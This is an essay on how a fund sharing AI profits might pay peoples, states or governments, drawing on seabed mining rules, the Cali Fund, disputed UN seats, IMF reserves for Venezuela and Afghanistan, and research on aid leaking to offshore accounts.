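The philosopher Leif Wenar starts from ordinary property law. Someone who buys a stolen watch does not normally become its owner, because the thief had no right to sell it. But when an armed group seizes a country and sells its oil, foreign buyers do become the legal owners. In *Blood Oil* (2015), Wenar argues that they shouldn't, because a country's resources belong to its people, a principle found in both main UN human rights covenants. In his view, a government may sell those resources only on the people's behalf.

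On Wenar's view, a government can have its people's consent to sell their country's resources without being a full democracy. But the people must be able to find out what it is selling, object without fear, and have some real chance of stopping the sale. A regime that imprisons anyone who asks about the oil money cannot claim its people's consent. Wenar wants importing countries to stop buying from such regimes. He also wants them to tax goods from countries that keep buying, and to hold the proceeds in trust for the people whose resources were stolen until they have a minimally accountable government.

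Wenar's argument gives the Congolese people rights over the cobalt in Congolese ground, but it gives no people a share of AI profits, such as the earnings of a software company in California. It is more useful for deciding who may receive the money. If an unaccountable regime can't validly sell what belongs to its people, it is hard to see how it could validly sign for money due to them. A fund that paid the regime would still owe the people, just as a bank still owes its customer after paying out on a forged cheque. Governments do not apply Wenar's test when they recognise one another, so a regime could fail it and still have the legal power to sign for its country.

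Holding the money in trust respects the people's ownership, but it can be cruel, because someone who needs a doctor this year gets no help from an account that opens after the dictator falls. Waiting may be acceptable if the claim belongs to the people as a body, which will still exist in thirty years, but many of the individuals alive today will have died by then. This is a strong reason to look for another payee before putting the money in trust.

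Peoples are also difficult to pay. A person can receive money through a phone account and a state through its treasury, but a people often has only a government that may not represent it. Kurds, for example, live mainly in Turkey, Iraq, Iran and Syria, and no single institution can accept payment on behalf of all of them. A fund that gave shares to peoples would have to decide which groups counted, and any government facing a separatist movement would fight that decision.

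### What governments can claim

The case for governments rests on self-determination. Citizens decide together, through their government, how much to spend on hospitals, roads and pensions. If a foreign fund sends cash to each of them, outsiders have decided that the money should go to private spending. This objection, which Dennis and colleagues also raised, gets stronger as the payments get larger. If they came to a third of national income, the fund's board would have more influence than the finance minister, and voters could not remove the board.

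Some goods also need a common buyer. A village cannot use separate payments of $10 to build a power grid or stop an epidemic.

Direct payments still leave a government some control over the money, because it can tax them. A parliament that would rather fund clinics can raise a tax and defend it to voters, who will notice it. But some poor states would struggle to collect such a tax, and a government might spend a lot of effort recovering money that a fund could have sent it.

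Paying the treasury isn't neutral either. A president who receives $1 billion can hire teachers or pay soldiers, and either choice will affect the president's hold on power. Any way of delivering a large sum changes the balance of power inside a country, so the principle that outsiders should not interfere doesn't by itself justify paying the government.

Self-determination matters more when citizens have more control over their government. If they control it, a transfer to the treasury lets them decide together how to use the gains. An outsider who bypasses a ruler they don't control is not overriding any decision of theirs. But outsiders have their own interests, and a frontier AI state might call any unfriendly government unaccountable. This is a good reason to write the test for accountability in advance and have someone other than a rival apply it.

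Even a good government only receives the money on behalf of the people who hold the claim. A family can't run a measles vaccination campaign, so it makes sense to pay the health ministry, but if the minister steals the money, the fund still owes the children protection from measles. If the claim belonged to the state, the transfer would settle the fund's debt, and the theft would be an internal matter for the country.

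### What each answer does to the money

Suppose a fund has $1,110 million for three countries. The poorest has 100 million people and an average income of $1,000, the middle one has 10 million people and an average of $10,000, and the richest has 1 million people and an average of $50,000. The table shows what each person would get under three rules if all the money reached them.

| Rule | Poorest country | Middle country | Richest country |
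|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share for each state | $3.70 | $37 | $370 |
| Equal share for each person | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| People weighted by the inverse of average income | $10.99 | $1.10 | $0.22 |

If states receive equal shares, each of the three countries gets $370 million. The poorest country has 90% of the people but receives only a third of the money. A person in the richest country gets a hundred times as much as a person in the poorest. Someone who thinks the claim belongs to states could accept this, but none of Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's arguments would support it.

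Giving every person an equal share already favours the poor in one sense, because $10 is 1% of average income in the poorest country and 0.02% in the richest.

The third rule divides each country's population by its average income, then shares the money in proportion to the results. This adds only 99 cents to each payment in the poorest country, because most of the money was going there anyway. People in the middle country lose $8.90 each, and those in the richest lose $9.78. A fund that needed all three governments' support might decide that the extra 99 cents was not worth a dispute. If the poorest country had been the small one, the same weighting would have added much more to each payment there.

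Weighting by national averages also treats everyone in a country as equally rich. A factory owner in the poorest country would receive $10.99 and an unemployed cleaner in the richest would receive 22 cents. If the claim is personal, payments ought to depend on each person's own income, but that requires records many poor countries do not have.

### The seabed belongs to mankind, but states would collect

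Governments have already written a claim for everyone into international law. In 1967 Malta's ambassador to the UN, Arvid Pardo, called for countries to exploit the deep seabed mainly in the interests of mankind, with particular regard to poor countries. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, vests all rights in the minerals of the international seabed "in mankind as a whole". The International Seabed Authority, an organisation of member states based in Jamaica, acts on mankind's behalf. In *A Framework for the Common Heritage Fund*, a report for the Authority, Charles Cooper describes the Authority as a trustee.

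Under Article 140 of the convention, seabed mining must benefit mankind, with particular consideration for developing states and for peoples who have not attained full independence. In *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2021), the International Seabed Authority's Finance Committee pointed out that only states that have joined the convention can be members, and that dependent territories and indigenous peoples have no way to take part. It suggested giving some preference to states that have such territories or peoples, so France, for example, might receive extra money on account of New Caledonia. But the committee couldn't see how the Authority would make sure that the benefits reached the people they were for, and it kept member states as the "beneficiary unit".

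It also thought it would be unfair for countries outside the convention to benefit in the same way, since members had funded the Authority for years. The United States has never ratified the convention, so Americans might get nothing from a resource that belongs to all mankind.

Although states collect the money, the draft formulas base each state's share on the claims of individuals. The committee reasoned that each person has an equal claim to the proceeds, so it began with each country's share of the population and then adjusted for income.

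The committee compared three formulas. What it calls the original formula works like the inverse-income rule in the table. A second version adds a minimum and a maximum share for any country. The third, the geometric mean, takes a square root before dividing up the money:

share of country *i* = √(*P*ᵢ × *w*ᵢ) ÷ the sum of the same quantity for every country

Here *P* is the country's share of total population, and *w* is the members' average income per head divided by the country's own. The formula is a compromise between counting people and counting states. Because of the square root, a country with a hundred times as many people as another, and the same average income, gets only ten times as much money, or a tenth as much per person.

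Applied to the $1,110 million example, it gives $9.96 a head in the poorest and middle countries and $14.09 in the richest. People on $50,000 a year would get the most because their country is small. A small country could also raise its total by about 41% by splitting in half.

By the committee's own figures, India had 20.51% of the member states' population and would receive 27.72% of the money under the original formula, but 7.23% under the geometric mean. Pakistan, with 3.19% of the population, would receive 3.18% under the geometric mean. Each Pakistani's share would then be nearly three times as large as each Indian's, although average income in Pakistan was only about a fifth lower.

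The committee still found that the geometric mean produced the least inequality and the most welfare of the three, although it said the differences were not great. That finding depends on what is compared. The International Seabed Authority's *Equitable sharing of financial and other benefits from deep seabed mining*, a web model that accompanies the formulas, ranks equal division first between states and the geometric mean second. Equal division between states is bound to look good when each state counts once, but it looks much worse to someone who thinks each person should.

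The payments could also be tiny. If the Authority had $500 million to distribute, India's 7.23% share would be about $36 million, or less than three cents per person. Tuvalu would get $62,500. The committee worried that such small payments would dissipate the benefits of the common heritage, and called this a major drawback of paying states directly.

The International Seabed Authority began to consider a common fund that could replace direct payments to states or run alongside them. Its *Development of rules, regulations and procedures on the equitable sharing* (2024) contains draft regulations for a Common Heritage Fund, which would pay for deep-sea research, regional centres, and training for scientists from developing countries. Member states would elect the fund's board, but the draft leaves the number of seats blank. The money might go to universities or research centres, and mankind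 would benefit from knowledge that anyone could use. This would avoid very small payments to countries such as Tuvalu, but a course in marine biology would do little for a farmer in landlocked Mali. In 2021, some members of the Authority's Finance Committee had already doubted that such a fund would give enough consideration to developing states.

Cooper, a consultant, tried to combine the two approaches. The Authority would use the geometric mean and an index of vulnerability to calculate a maximum allocation for each eligible state. The state would have a right to apply for this money rather than a right to payment, and would receive it only after submitting an acceptable proposal. Cooper would set aside 20% to top up exceptional projects, and would offer grants of up to $15,000 to help applicants prepare. A $15,000 grant is about a quarter of what Tuvalu would have received from $500 million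 under the 2021 formula.

The convention's second sharing rule gives the claim to states rather than to mankind. Under Article 82, coastal states must pay when they extract oil, gas or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles out. They owe nothing for the first five years of production at a site and 1% of its value or volume in the sixth, rising to 7% from the twelfth year on. The Authority must distribute this money to member states, taking particular account of the least developed and the landlocked. The Finance Committee concluded in 2021 that the Authority was only a channel for these payments and could not put them into a fund. Cooper disagrees, arguing that the negotiators chose to send payments "through the Authority" when they could have sent them directly to states.

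None of this was settled by late 2026. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Report of the Finance Committee* (2026), the committee discussed Cooper's report in July, along with whether to distribute the money directly and what conditions to put on its use. It recommended more work based on the 2024 draft. The Authority's Assembly, in which every member state sits, makes the final decision.

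There is also no mining revenue to share yet. The Authority's Council met in March 2026 without finishing its mining rules or approving any mining, according to JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026). About 40 countries had backed a moratorium by the end of 2025, according to the Mining.com article *ISA rules leave seabed mining stuck without benefit sharing*. If mining begins, the Authority's running costs will be paid first. The Authority must also set money aside to help developing countries whose mines suffer from the competition. A study commissioned by Greenpeace International found that states would receive extremely small amounts in a scenario with six mining sites starting in the early 2030s. Greenpeace campaigns against deep-sea mining, but the Authority's own figures for Tuvalu and India also suggest this.

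### Genetic data and the Cali Fund

Indigenous peoples have a more definite place in the Cali Fund, which governments agreed to create at a UN biodiversity conference in Colombia in 2024. The fund concerns digital sequence information, meaning the genetic code of plants, animals and microbes stored in databases. A company can use this data to develop a drug or a seed without visiting the forest where the organism lived. AI developers similarly train models on a vast stock of public writing, and in both cases it can be very hard to trace a profit to particular contributors.

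The fund asks companies that use the data to contribute 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue. At least half of the money should go towards needs that indigenous peoples and local communities identify themselves. It can reach them through their governments or institutions they choose. This deals with part of the problem that the Seabed Authority's committee could not solve, because a community without a state can be a beneficiary and choose who receives the money on its behalf.

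But the fund, which opened in February 2025, has almost no money to distribute. By 20 October 2026 it had collected $7,085, according to The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). The money came from three companies, according to EconoTimes' *Cali Fund Collects Just US$7,085 From Three Companies Since Launch* (2026). At the suggested rate, a single company with profits of $708,500 would owe that much. Half of the money, about $3,540, would be shared among all the world's indigenous peoples and local communities.

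Contributions to the Cali Fund are voluntary, which probably explains much of the shortfall. Some of the industry also opposed the terms. Sherrington and Healy (2026), in *How Big Pharma Tried to Weaken the Rules*, describe documents in which an international association of drug companies called for a "radical rethink" of the reasoning behind the fund. The Windfall Clause would also be voluntary, although companies that signed it would be bound by contract. The Cali Fund's experience suggests that getting companies to sign may be the hardest part.

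Governments returned to the subject at a conference in Armenia in October 2026, which ended with few concrete steps, according to Eco-Business' *COP17*. The conference president's draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Digital sequence information on genetic resources*, keeps the suggested rates and proposes a working group to report to the next conference. It also reaffirms states' sovereign rights over their natural resources, so governments would keep their own claim alongside that of indigenous peoples. The draft calls for views on what counts as direct or indirect use of the data, which a company would need to know to tell whether it was supposed to pay.

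## Who can sign for a country whose government is disputed?

Even if a government only receives money on behalf of its people, a fund must know which government to pay. No single body settles this, so each organisation decides for itself whom to deal with, and they often disagree. In November 2024 the UN accepted the credentials of Venezuela's delegation, although the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had not dealt with Venezuela since 2019. Disputes over who governs have kept billions of dollars from Venezuelans and Afghans for years, even when the money plainly belonged to their countries.

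### Recognition and effective control

International law separates a state from its government. Afghanistan remained the same state, with the same treaties and debts, after the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Other governments then had to choose whom to deal with. Recognition is a political decision to accept someone as entitled to act for a state. A government has effective control if it runs the territory, collects the taxes and commands the police, whether or not other governments recognize it.

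An arbitration in 1923 tested whether controlling a country is enough to sign for it. Federico Tinoco had seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and fled two years later, and his successors cancelled his deals. Britain had never recognised Tinoco, but it demanded that Costa Rica honour his debts to British claimants, including the Royal Bank of Canada. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, decided that Tinoco's government could bind Costa Rica because it had controlled the country. The bank still lost its claim against Costa Rica because it had known that Tinoco wanted the money to support himself abroad.

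By Taft's reasoning, if a fund paid a ruler whom nobody recognises, the country would have to accept the payment as made, unless the fund knew that he would keep the money for himself. The rule is sensible for a lender, but it doesn't settle whether a fund should pay such a ruler.

### How the UN fills a disputed seat

Every year each UN member names its delegation in a letter from its head of state, head of government or foreign minister. A nine-member Credentials Committee checks the letters, and the General Assembly votes on its report. This is usually a formality. The *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) lists 84 countries that had sent formal credentials, including Venezuela, and 106 that had sent something less formal, which the committee also accepted. Sierra Leone had sent nothing. Myanmar and Afghanistan had each sent two letters naming different people.

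The committee postponed both cases without a vote. It had first done so in December 2021, as UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* reported, and did so again a year later, when Libya's seat was also in dispute. Postponement favours whoever already holds the seat because, as Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022) explained, it leaves the current envoys in place.

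The UN does not have to seat whoever controls a country's territory. A 1950 General Assembly resolution says only that the UN should consider rival claims in light of the UN Charter's purposes and the circumstances of each case. This has helped envoys of elected governments in Myanmar and Afghanistan, but it also helped the Khmer Rouge. After Vietnam's army drove them out of Phnom Penh in 1979, the Assembly went on seating their representatives for years, although their government had killed well over a million Cambodians.

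### Myanmar and Afghanistan

Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in February 2021. Its ambassador to the UN, Kyaw Moe Tun, denounced the coup in the General Assembly, and the new rulers dismissed him the next day. He still holds the seat and now represents the National Unity Government, which opponents of the coup formed. In September 2026 the military-backed government announced that it had revoked his status, according to AsiaOne's *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy* (2026). It wants to replace him with a former colonel, Aung Thurein. On 2 December the Credentials Committee again deferred its decision on Myanmar's seat, as DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reported. The committee's members this year included China and Russia as well as the United States and Belgium.

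The UN seat gives Kyaw Moe Tun a platform but very little power inside Myanmar. He and his delegation made 76 statements at UN meetings during the 2024–25 session, according to a National Unity Government statement in Mizzima's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative* (2025). 191 organisations welcomed the latest decision in a joint statement, published as Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), but acknowledged that the seat doesn't protect civilians from airstrikes. DVB counted at least 100 people killed in 63 military airstrikes in the two weeks after 19 November, when the International Court of Justice found that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya.

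If an AI fund paid whoever holds a country's UN seat, the person signing for Myanmar would be an ambassador in New York who cannot give orders to the central bank or the health ministry. The army can give those orders, but it has no delegate to sign. The UN seat may be a reasonable way to decide who votes on a fund's rules, but it is a poor way to decide who should receive its money.

Afghanistan's UN seat has become less useful even as a platform. *A System Working* (Andisha, 2026) noted in August that the Taliban still didn't hold it five years after taking power. Nasir Andisha is an ambassador of the republic the Taliban overthrew, so he has an interest in the matter. But his side hasn't benefited much from the seat either. In September 2026, for the sixth year running, no Afghan representative addressed the General Assembly's annual debate, according to *Afghanistan Absent From UN General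 Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* (Rahmati, 2026).

Afghanistan has also lost its vote because of unpaid dues. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions cannot vote in the Assembly unless the Assembly accepts that the arrears were beyond the member's control. In October 2025 the Assembly made exceptions for Bolivia and for Sao Tome and Principe. Afghanistan's envoy protested that his country had been denied an exception for a second year, and blamed the Taliban for the arrears, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Endorses Awaza Political Declaration of Commitment to Landlocked Developing Countries*. The envoy has no tax revenue to pay the dues, and the Taliban, who collect the taxes, have little reason to pay for a vote that he would cast. An AI fund that let only paid-up members vote could exclude a country with a disputed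 government in the same way.

### Reserves that nobody could spend

The clearest test of what happens to shared money came in August 2021, when the IMF created $650 billion of special drawing rights, or SDRs. These are reserve assets that a government can't spend directly but can exchange for dollars or euros with other IMF members. The government pays interest on the SDRs it has exchanged, but does not have to repay a loan or accept conditions on what it buys.

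The IMF credited every member without requiring an application. Each share was proportional to the member's quota, which broadly reflects the size of its economy and also determines most of its votes. Venezuela's share was about $5.1 billion, or roughly $180 per person, and Afghanistan's was about $440 million, or $11 per person. The allocation took effect on 23 August, eight days after the Taliban entered Kabul.

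Neither country could use its new SDRs. The IMF relies on its members' views, weighted by voting power, to determine who governs a member country. Under its April 2026 guidance, a government qualifies for recognition if countries with more than 50% of the total votes recognise it or deal with it (IMF, 2026). The United States has about 16.5% of the votes and the G7 countries together have about 41%, so a government supported by many small countries can easily fall short.

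In 2019, Nicolás Maduro controlled Venezuela, but the United States and dozens of other governments recognised an opposition leader, Juan Guaidó, as interim president. The IMF stopped dealing with Venezuela that March. Guaidó never controlled the ministries, and his own allies dissolved his interim government at the end of 2022. By then there was little dispute over who governed, but the IMF's pause lasted another three years because Maduro still lacked recognition from members holding a majority of the IMF's votes.

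This changed only after US forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and Washington backed his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting president. The Trump administration then pressed the IMF to work with her, according to the Washington Examiner's *IMF resumes relations with Venezuelan authorities for first time since 2019* (2026). On 16 April, the IMF (2026) announced that members with a majority of the votes supported dealing with her government. The World Bank (2026) resumed dealings the same day, based on the IMF's poll.

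The IMF's test is clear, and the IMF can apply it without judging a country's politics. But it leaves the decision with the largest shareholders, and one of them had just removed the previous president by force. A frontier AI state with a large share of an AI fund's votes would have the same influence over which governments got paid.

By May Venezuela had access to its SDRs and had not asked for a loan, according to the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026). On 24 June two earthquakes killed at least 5,069 people. In July Venezuela withdrew $346 million for reconstruction, according to Xinhua's *委内瑞拉从IMF提取3.46亿美元用于震后重建* (2026). This was the country's first use of its IMF reserves since dealings resumed, according to Martinez's *Venezuela Unfreezes $346M in IMF Reserves After Quakes* (2026).

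The $346 million came from Venezuela's reserve tranche, the part of its membership subscription that it can take back when it needs to, and not from the SDRs. The IMF had valued the reserve tranche and the SDRs together at $4.9 billion in April, so most of the money was still there. At the end of July Rodríguez was discussing with the IMF how to use reserves for the recovery, according to Jornal Económico's *Venezuela/Sismos* (2026). Venezuela could not have used any of these reserves if the earthquakes had struck three months earlier.

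The Taliban are much further from a majority. In July 2025 Russia, which has less than 3% of the IMF's votes, became the first country to recognise their government.

*The IMF Counted Votes on Venezuela. Britain Uses a Different Rule* (The Rio Times, July 2026) points out that other holders of Venezuela's money apply other tests. The Bank of England holds gold that belongs to Venezuela's central bank. Maduro and Guaidó each appointed a board to run that bank, and both boards claimed the gold. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that British courts must accept the British government's own statement of whom it recognises. So a country's access to its SDRs can depend on a weighted count of IMF members' views, while its access to its gold depends on the decision of a single foreign government.

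### The Afghan Fund

When the Taliban took Kabul, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank had on deposit at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. In February 2022 President Biden set aside half for the Afghan people. The other half stayed in New York, where relatives of people killed in the September 11 attacks were trying to collect on judgments they had won against the Taliban.

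In 2023 a federal judge ruled that the relatives could not take the central bank's money to pay the Taliban's debts. Allowing it would have meant treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, and he held that only the president could decide to do that. The refusal to recognise the Taliban, which had stopped Afghans from using their reserves, also stopped the relatives from taking them.

The $3.5 billion for the Afghan people went to a new foundation in Geneva, the Fund for the Afghan People (the Afghan Fund). The United States and Switzerland announced it in September 2022, and it keeps the money at the Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks. Two of its first four trustees were Afghan economists: Anwar ul-Haq Ahady, a former finance minister and central bank governor, and Shah Mehrabi, a member of the central bank's governing council. The other two represented the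 Swiss and US governments. Afghans living under the Taliban had no part in choosing the trustees.

The fund exists to protect the reserves and help stabilize the Afghan economy. Trustees could use it to print banknotes, for example, or to pay what the country owes international lenders, but it is not meant for food aid. The long-term aim is to return the money to the central bank, but the United States first wants the bank to show that it is free of political interference and can stop money laundering and terrorist financing. That could take a long time, because the Taliban have put their own people in charge of the bank.

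In January 2025 the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported that the fund had grown to nearly $4 billion and had paid out nothing for Afghans' benefit. Its interest roughly equalled Afghanistan's share of the 2021 SDR allocation.

The fund's trustees have done well at keeping Afghanistan's reserves safe, but much less well at making them useful to their owners. The fund's defenders can fairly say that a country keeps reserves for emergencies and to support its currency, and that spending them on one hungry winter would leave nothing for the next. But reserves only support a currency if somebody can use them when it falls. Afghanistan had an economic collapse and a hunger crisis in the year before the fund was set up, which was about as clear an emergency as a central bank is likely to face.

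### Who holds Venezuela's oil money

A government can have backers and still not control its country's income, as Venezuela's oil shows. On 9 January 2026, days after Maduro's capture, President Trump signed an executive order, *Safeguarding Venezuelan Oil Revenue for the Good of the American and Venezuelan People*, covering proceeds from Venezuelan oil that the US government holds in Treasury accounts. The order treats the money as Venezuela's property and prevents the country's many creditors from seizing it, but the US secretary of state decides what it may be spent on.

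Venezuela has defaulted on its debts, so without protection from creditors, bondholders and oil companies with old claims might have taken the proceeds of the first cargoes before any reached a Venezuelan hospital. But an ordinary trustee must act only for the beneficiary, and this order's title names the American people ahead of the Venezuelans. The United States, as custodian, also buys Venezuelan oil and has companies that want to produce it, so it could easily hold money back to win a concession.

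Leif Wenar proposed holding the proceeds of stolen oil in trust only until the people had a minimally accountable government. The order doesn't make release of the money depend on an election or any other test that Venezuelans could meet.

### People without a full seat

Some people live under a government that functions well enough but many countries do not recognize as the government of a state. Whether they would get anything from an AI fund could depend on which organization's membership list the fund copied.

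Kosovo is not a UN member, and Russia, China and Serbia are among the countries that do not recognise it. It still joined the IMF in 2009 and received SDRs worth about $110 million in 2021. Taiwan has more than ten times as many people but belongs to neither organisation, so it received none. An AI fund for UN members would leave out both. Excluding Taiwan would be especially odd, since the fund's money would come partly from earnings from TSMC's chips. But China would almost certainly refuse to join a fund that treated Taiwan as a state.

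A fund could avoid this argument by admitting "economies" or "territories", as some trade bodies do. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a customs territory. A fund that pays individuals could go further and count residents without assigning them to a state. Either method would be easier for China to accept, probably because neither gives those residents a vote.

The UN treats Palestine as a non-member observer state, and the Palestinian Authority can sign agreements and run ministries. But under a 1994 agreement Israel collects much of the Authority's tax revenue, and it has repeatedly withheld some. In early 2024 Israel would not release money that the Authority meant to spend in Gaza, and the Authority refused to accept the rest without it. Norway agreed to hold the disputed money, which allowed the Authority to take the rest. The trust worked because it covered only the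 disputed money and both sides could tolerate Norway as trustee.

Morocco controls most of Western Sahara, while the Polisario Front, an independence movement, runs refugee camps across the border in Algeria. Paying whoever controls the land would send the refugees' share to Morocco. A scheme could instead let an international agency claim their share on the refugees' behalf. The UN Compensation Commission allowed this after Iraq invaded Kuwait, for people who had no government to file their claims.

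### Three rules, and whom each one harms

Suppose an AI fund owes $10 a year to each of 30 million people in a country where an army has just overthrown the elected government. That is $300 million a year. The fund could pay the army, hold the money in trust or pay through another body.

Paying whoever controls the territory gets money to the ministries fastest, and public employees such as nurses and teachers may keep their salaries. But it harms the people the army is fighting, even if the fund pays only for clinics, because money that would have gone to clinics can go to the army instead. It also harms people in other countries, because ambitious generals there learn that taking the capital brings an income of $300 million a year. Pogge made a similar argument about the power to borrow and to sell oil in a country's name, which the world gives to almost anyone who seizes a government.

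If the fund holds the money in trust, neither the army nor anyone else gets any of it. At a death rate of eight per thousand a year, about 1.2 million of the 30 million people would die before a five-year freeze ended. The poorest would lose most, since they have no savings to live on while they wait. After five years the trust would also hold $1.5 billion plus interest, a prize for whoever wins power. A new government might receive all of it at once and be no better able to spend it well than the old one was.

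Money paid through another body can reach people during the dispute. In December 2021, donors to a World Bank trust fund for Afghanistan agreed to send $280 million to two UN agencies, UNICEF and the World Food Programme, for health and food. Guaidó's side tried something similar by paying Venezuelan health workers. But the country's own institutions lose staff and experience to agencies that answer to donors. The approach also fails people in places the agencies can't reach, often because the army won't let them through. And it works better for vaccines than for a power grid or a central bank, so some of a government's work would stop.

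The length of the dispute should affect the choice. Holding the money in trust for a few months does limited damage as long as somebody else pays for food and medicine. After several years a trust is very hard to defend, and Venezuela and Afghanistan suggest that it is realistic to expect a dispute to last that long. An AI fund could set a deadline in advance. For example, it could hold a disputed country's money for six months, then start spending each new year's share through other bodies, whether or not the dispute had been settled. The army and any foreign government that preferred to keep the money frozen would then have less to gain from waiting.

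## What happens when the money goes to governments?

Most countries have a single government that nobody disputes, and paying it is usually the simplest way to share money with a whole population. It already has a treasury and ministries that run schools and clinics. But a ruler with income from abroad needs taxpayers less, and researchers have linked such income to longer-lasting autocracies and to growing deposits in secretive banks. How much goes missing depends heavily on how the payments work. In the 1990s the UN split the proceeds of Iraq's oil between two programs. One bought food for Iraqis, and Saddam Hussein's government extracted about $1.8 billion from it. The other compensated about 1.5 million victims of the invasion of Kuwait, mostly through their own governments, and its known losses were far smaller.

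### A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers

To collect taxes, a government needs businesses that make money and people who will hand over part of it without constant force. Taxpayers can hide their income, go on strike or move abroad, so rulers have often had to offer them something in return, such as courts, roads or a parliament. Political scientists use the term "unearned income" for money that governments receive without this bargain. Oil revenue is the usual example, and foreign aid is another.

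A president might collect $800 million a year in taxes and start to receive another $400 million from an AI fund. He could cut taxes by $100 million, so that fewer people had a reason to complain. He could spend $200 million on public jobs in districts that support him and $100 million on the police. If angry citizens then refused to pay their taxes, he could hold out longer with the fund's money. He could do all this without stealing anything, and every payment could appear in a published budget.

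Critics of this theory reply that money mostly strengthens whatever institutions a country already has. Norway found oil in 1969, when it had an elected parliament, independent courts and a capable civil service. Equatorial Guinea found its large oil fields in the 1990s, under a president who had taken power in a coup in 1979. Both countries became much richer, but only Norwegians could vote out a government that wasted the money.

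If the critics are right, an AI fund could safely pay governments that their citizens can remove. But many of the world's poorest people live under governments they can't remove, and the fund would still have to decide what to do about those. Writing new rules just before the money arrives may not help much, since Chad's government weakened its oil revenue law soon after the oil began to flow. Another option is to pay citizens a dividend and let the government tax some of it back, which would restore the bargain in which citizens pay taxes and the government answers to them.

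### Does outside money keep autocrats in power?

*The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (Ahmed 2012) tested the theory on 97 countries between 1975 and 2004. It used duration models, which estimate how likely a government is to fall at a given moment if it has survived until then. In more autocratic countries, foreign aid and remittances made a change of government, regime collapse, and major unrest less likely.

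Ahmed argues that autocrats benefit from remittances even though migrants send the money to their families and the government never touches it. If families can pay for their own doctors, the government can spend less on clinics and more on its supporters. Paying individuals may therefore not fully solve the problem of unearned income.

In studies like this, cause and effect may run the other way, since donors may prefer governments that already look secure. Gulf aid offers a way around this problem. When oil prices soared in 1973, Gulf states began giving large grants to poorer Muslim countries that had no oil. The grants came with few conditions, and they rose and fell with the price of oil, which the recipients' politics did not determine. According to a Beedie School of Business account of research by Eric Werker and Faisal Ahmed, the aid helped recipient governments hold off rebellions.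 It made power more worth fighting for, but it also paid for the means to crush a revolt, so potential rebels hesitated.

The donors may also have been protecting themselves. *Unobserved State Fragility and the Political Transfer Problem* (Ahmed and Werker, 2012) presents a theoretical model in which an autocrat with a windfall can gain by giving some of it away, because a smaller fortune makes his own state a less tempting prize for insurgents. The model suggests that a generous payer may not care much how the recipient governs.

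Heavy aid may also damage democracies. *The Curse of Aid* (Djankov, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol, 2012) studied 108 recipient countries and found that receiving a lot of aid over five years lowered a country's score on a ten-point democracy index by half a point to one point.

Carnegie and Marinov (2017) found the opposite for European aid in *Foreign Aid, Human Rights, and Democracy Promotion*. The presidency of the Council of the European Union rotates among member states every six months, in an order fixed in advance. When a former colonial power held the presidency while officials were drawing up the budget, its former colonies received considerably more aid. Nothing had changed in those countries to explain the increase, so any later difference in their politics probably came from the aid. Their records on human rights and democracy improved, but the improvement faded once the extra aid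 ended. Carnegie and Marinov attribute the improvement to the conditions attached to the aid.

These findings are compatible if the effect of aid depends on what donors ask for in return. Gulf donors asked for little, while European donors wanted political reform. An AI dividend that every government was entitled to, with no conditions, would be more like Gulf aid or oil revenue.

### Aid payments and offshore accounts

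Stolen aid is hard to measure because nobody publishes accounts of it. Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers (2022), in *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid*, looked for signs of it in banking statistics. They focused on the 22 countries that depended most on the World Bank, where its payments averaged at least 2% of GDP a year between 1990 and 2010. They compared the timing of those payments with confidential quarterly data on deposits that each country's residents held in 45 foreign banking centres. Seventeen were havens known for secrecy, such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands, and the other 28 included Germany and France.

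When a country received World Bank money worth 1% of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens grew by an extra 3.4% in the same quarter. Their deposits in the other centres did not grow, and their haven deposits showed no unusual change in the four quarters before or after the payment.

To turn this into a leakage rate, take a country with a GDP of $10 billion. If its haven deposits equalled 2.2% of GDP, as in the average country in the sample, they would total $220 million. A World Bank payment of $100 million would be associated with a 3.4% rise in those deposits, or about $7.5 million, which is 7.5% of the payment.

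The rate was higher in countries that depended more on aid, reaching about 15% in the seven where World Bank payments exceeded 3% of GDP. When Andersen and colleagues widened the sample to the 46 countries that received at least 1% of GDP, the rate fell to about 4%, which they could not distinguish from zero. An AI dividend could easily put poor countries in the most dependent group. Even $30 a head, which the Windfall Clause might yield, is 3% of income in a country where the average is $1,000 a year.

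The banking data do not show who owned the haven deposits. They might have been the profits of local builders on World Bank projects, but then deposits should have risen more where local firms had won more of the contracts, and they rose less. Deposits also rose more for corrupt countries and when the World Bank later judged a project unsatisfactory. This fits theft by officials or their friends, although most of those differences were not statistically significant.

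The estimate could well be too low, because it leaves out villas, luxury goods and accounts that people hold through shell companies. The other 92.5% did not necessarily reach the people it was for either, since money can stay in the country and still be wasted.

Earlier research by Andersen and others found a leakage rate of 15% for oil revenue in countries with weak political institutions. Andersen and colleagues suggest that aid leaks less because donors watch how recipients spend it. An AI fund that stopped checking how governments spend the money, to respect their independence, might lose that advantage.

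### A grant for clinics that pays for something else

Because money is fungible, what turned up offshore could have been a government's own money, freed by the aid, rather than the aid itself. Suppose a government plans to spend $60 million on clinics. A fund then gives it $50 million for clinics, and it cuts its own spending on them to $20 million, which frees $40 million for other uses.

| | Without the grant | With the grant |
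|---|---|---|
| Government's own money for clinics | $60 million | $20 million |
| Fund's money for clinics | None | $50 million |
| Total for clinics | $60 million | $70 million |
| Government money freed for other uses | None | $40 million |

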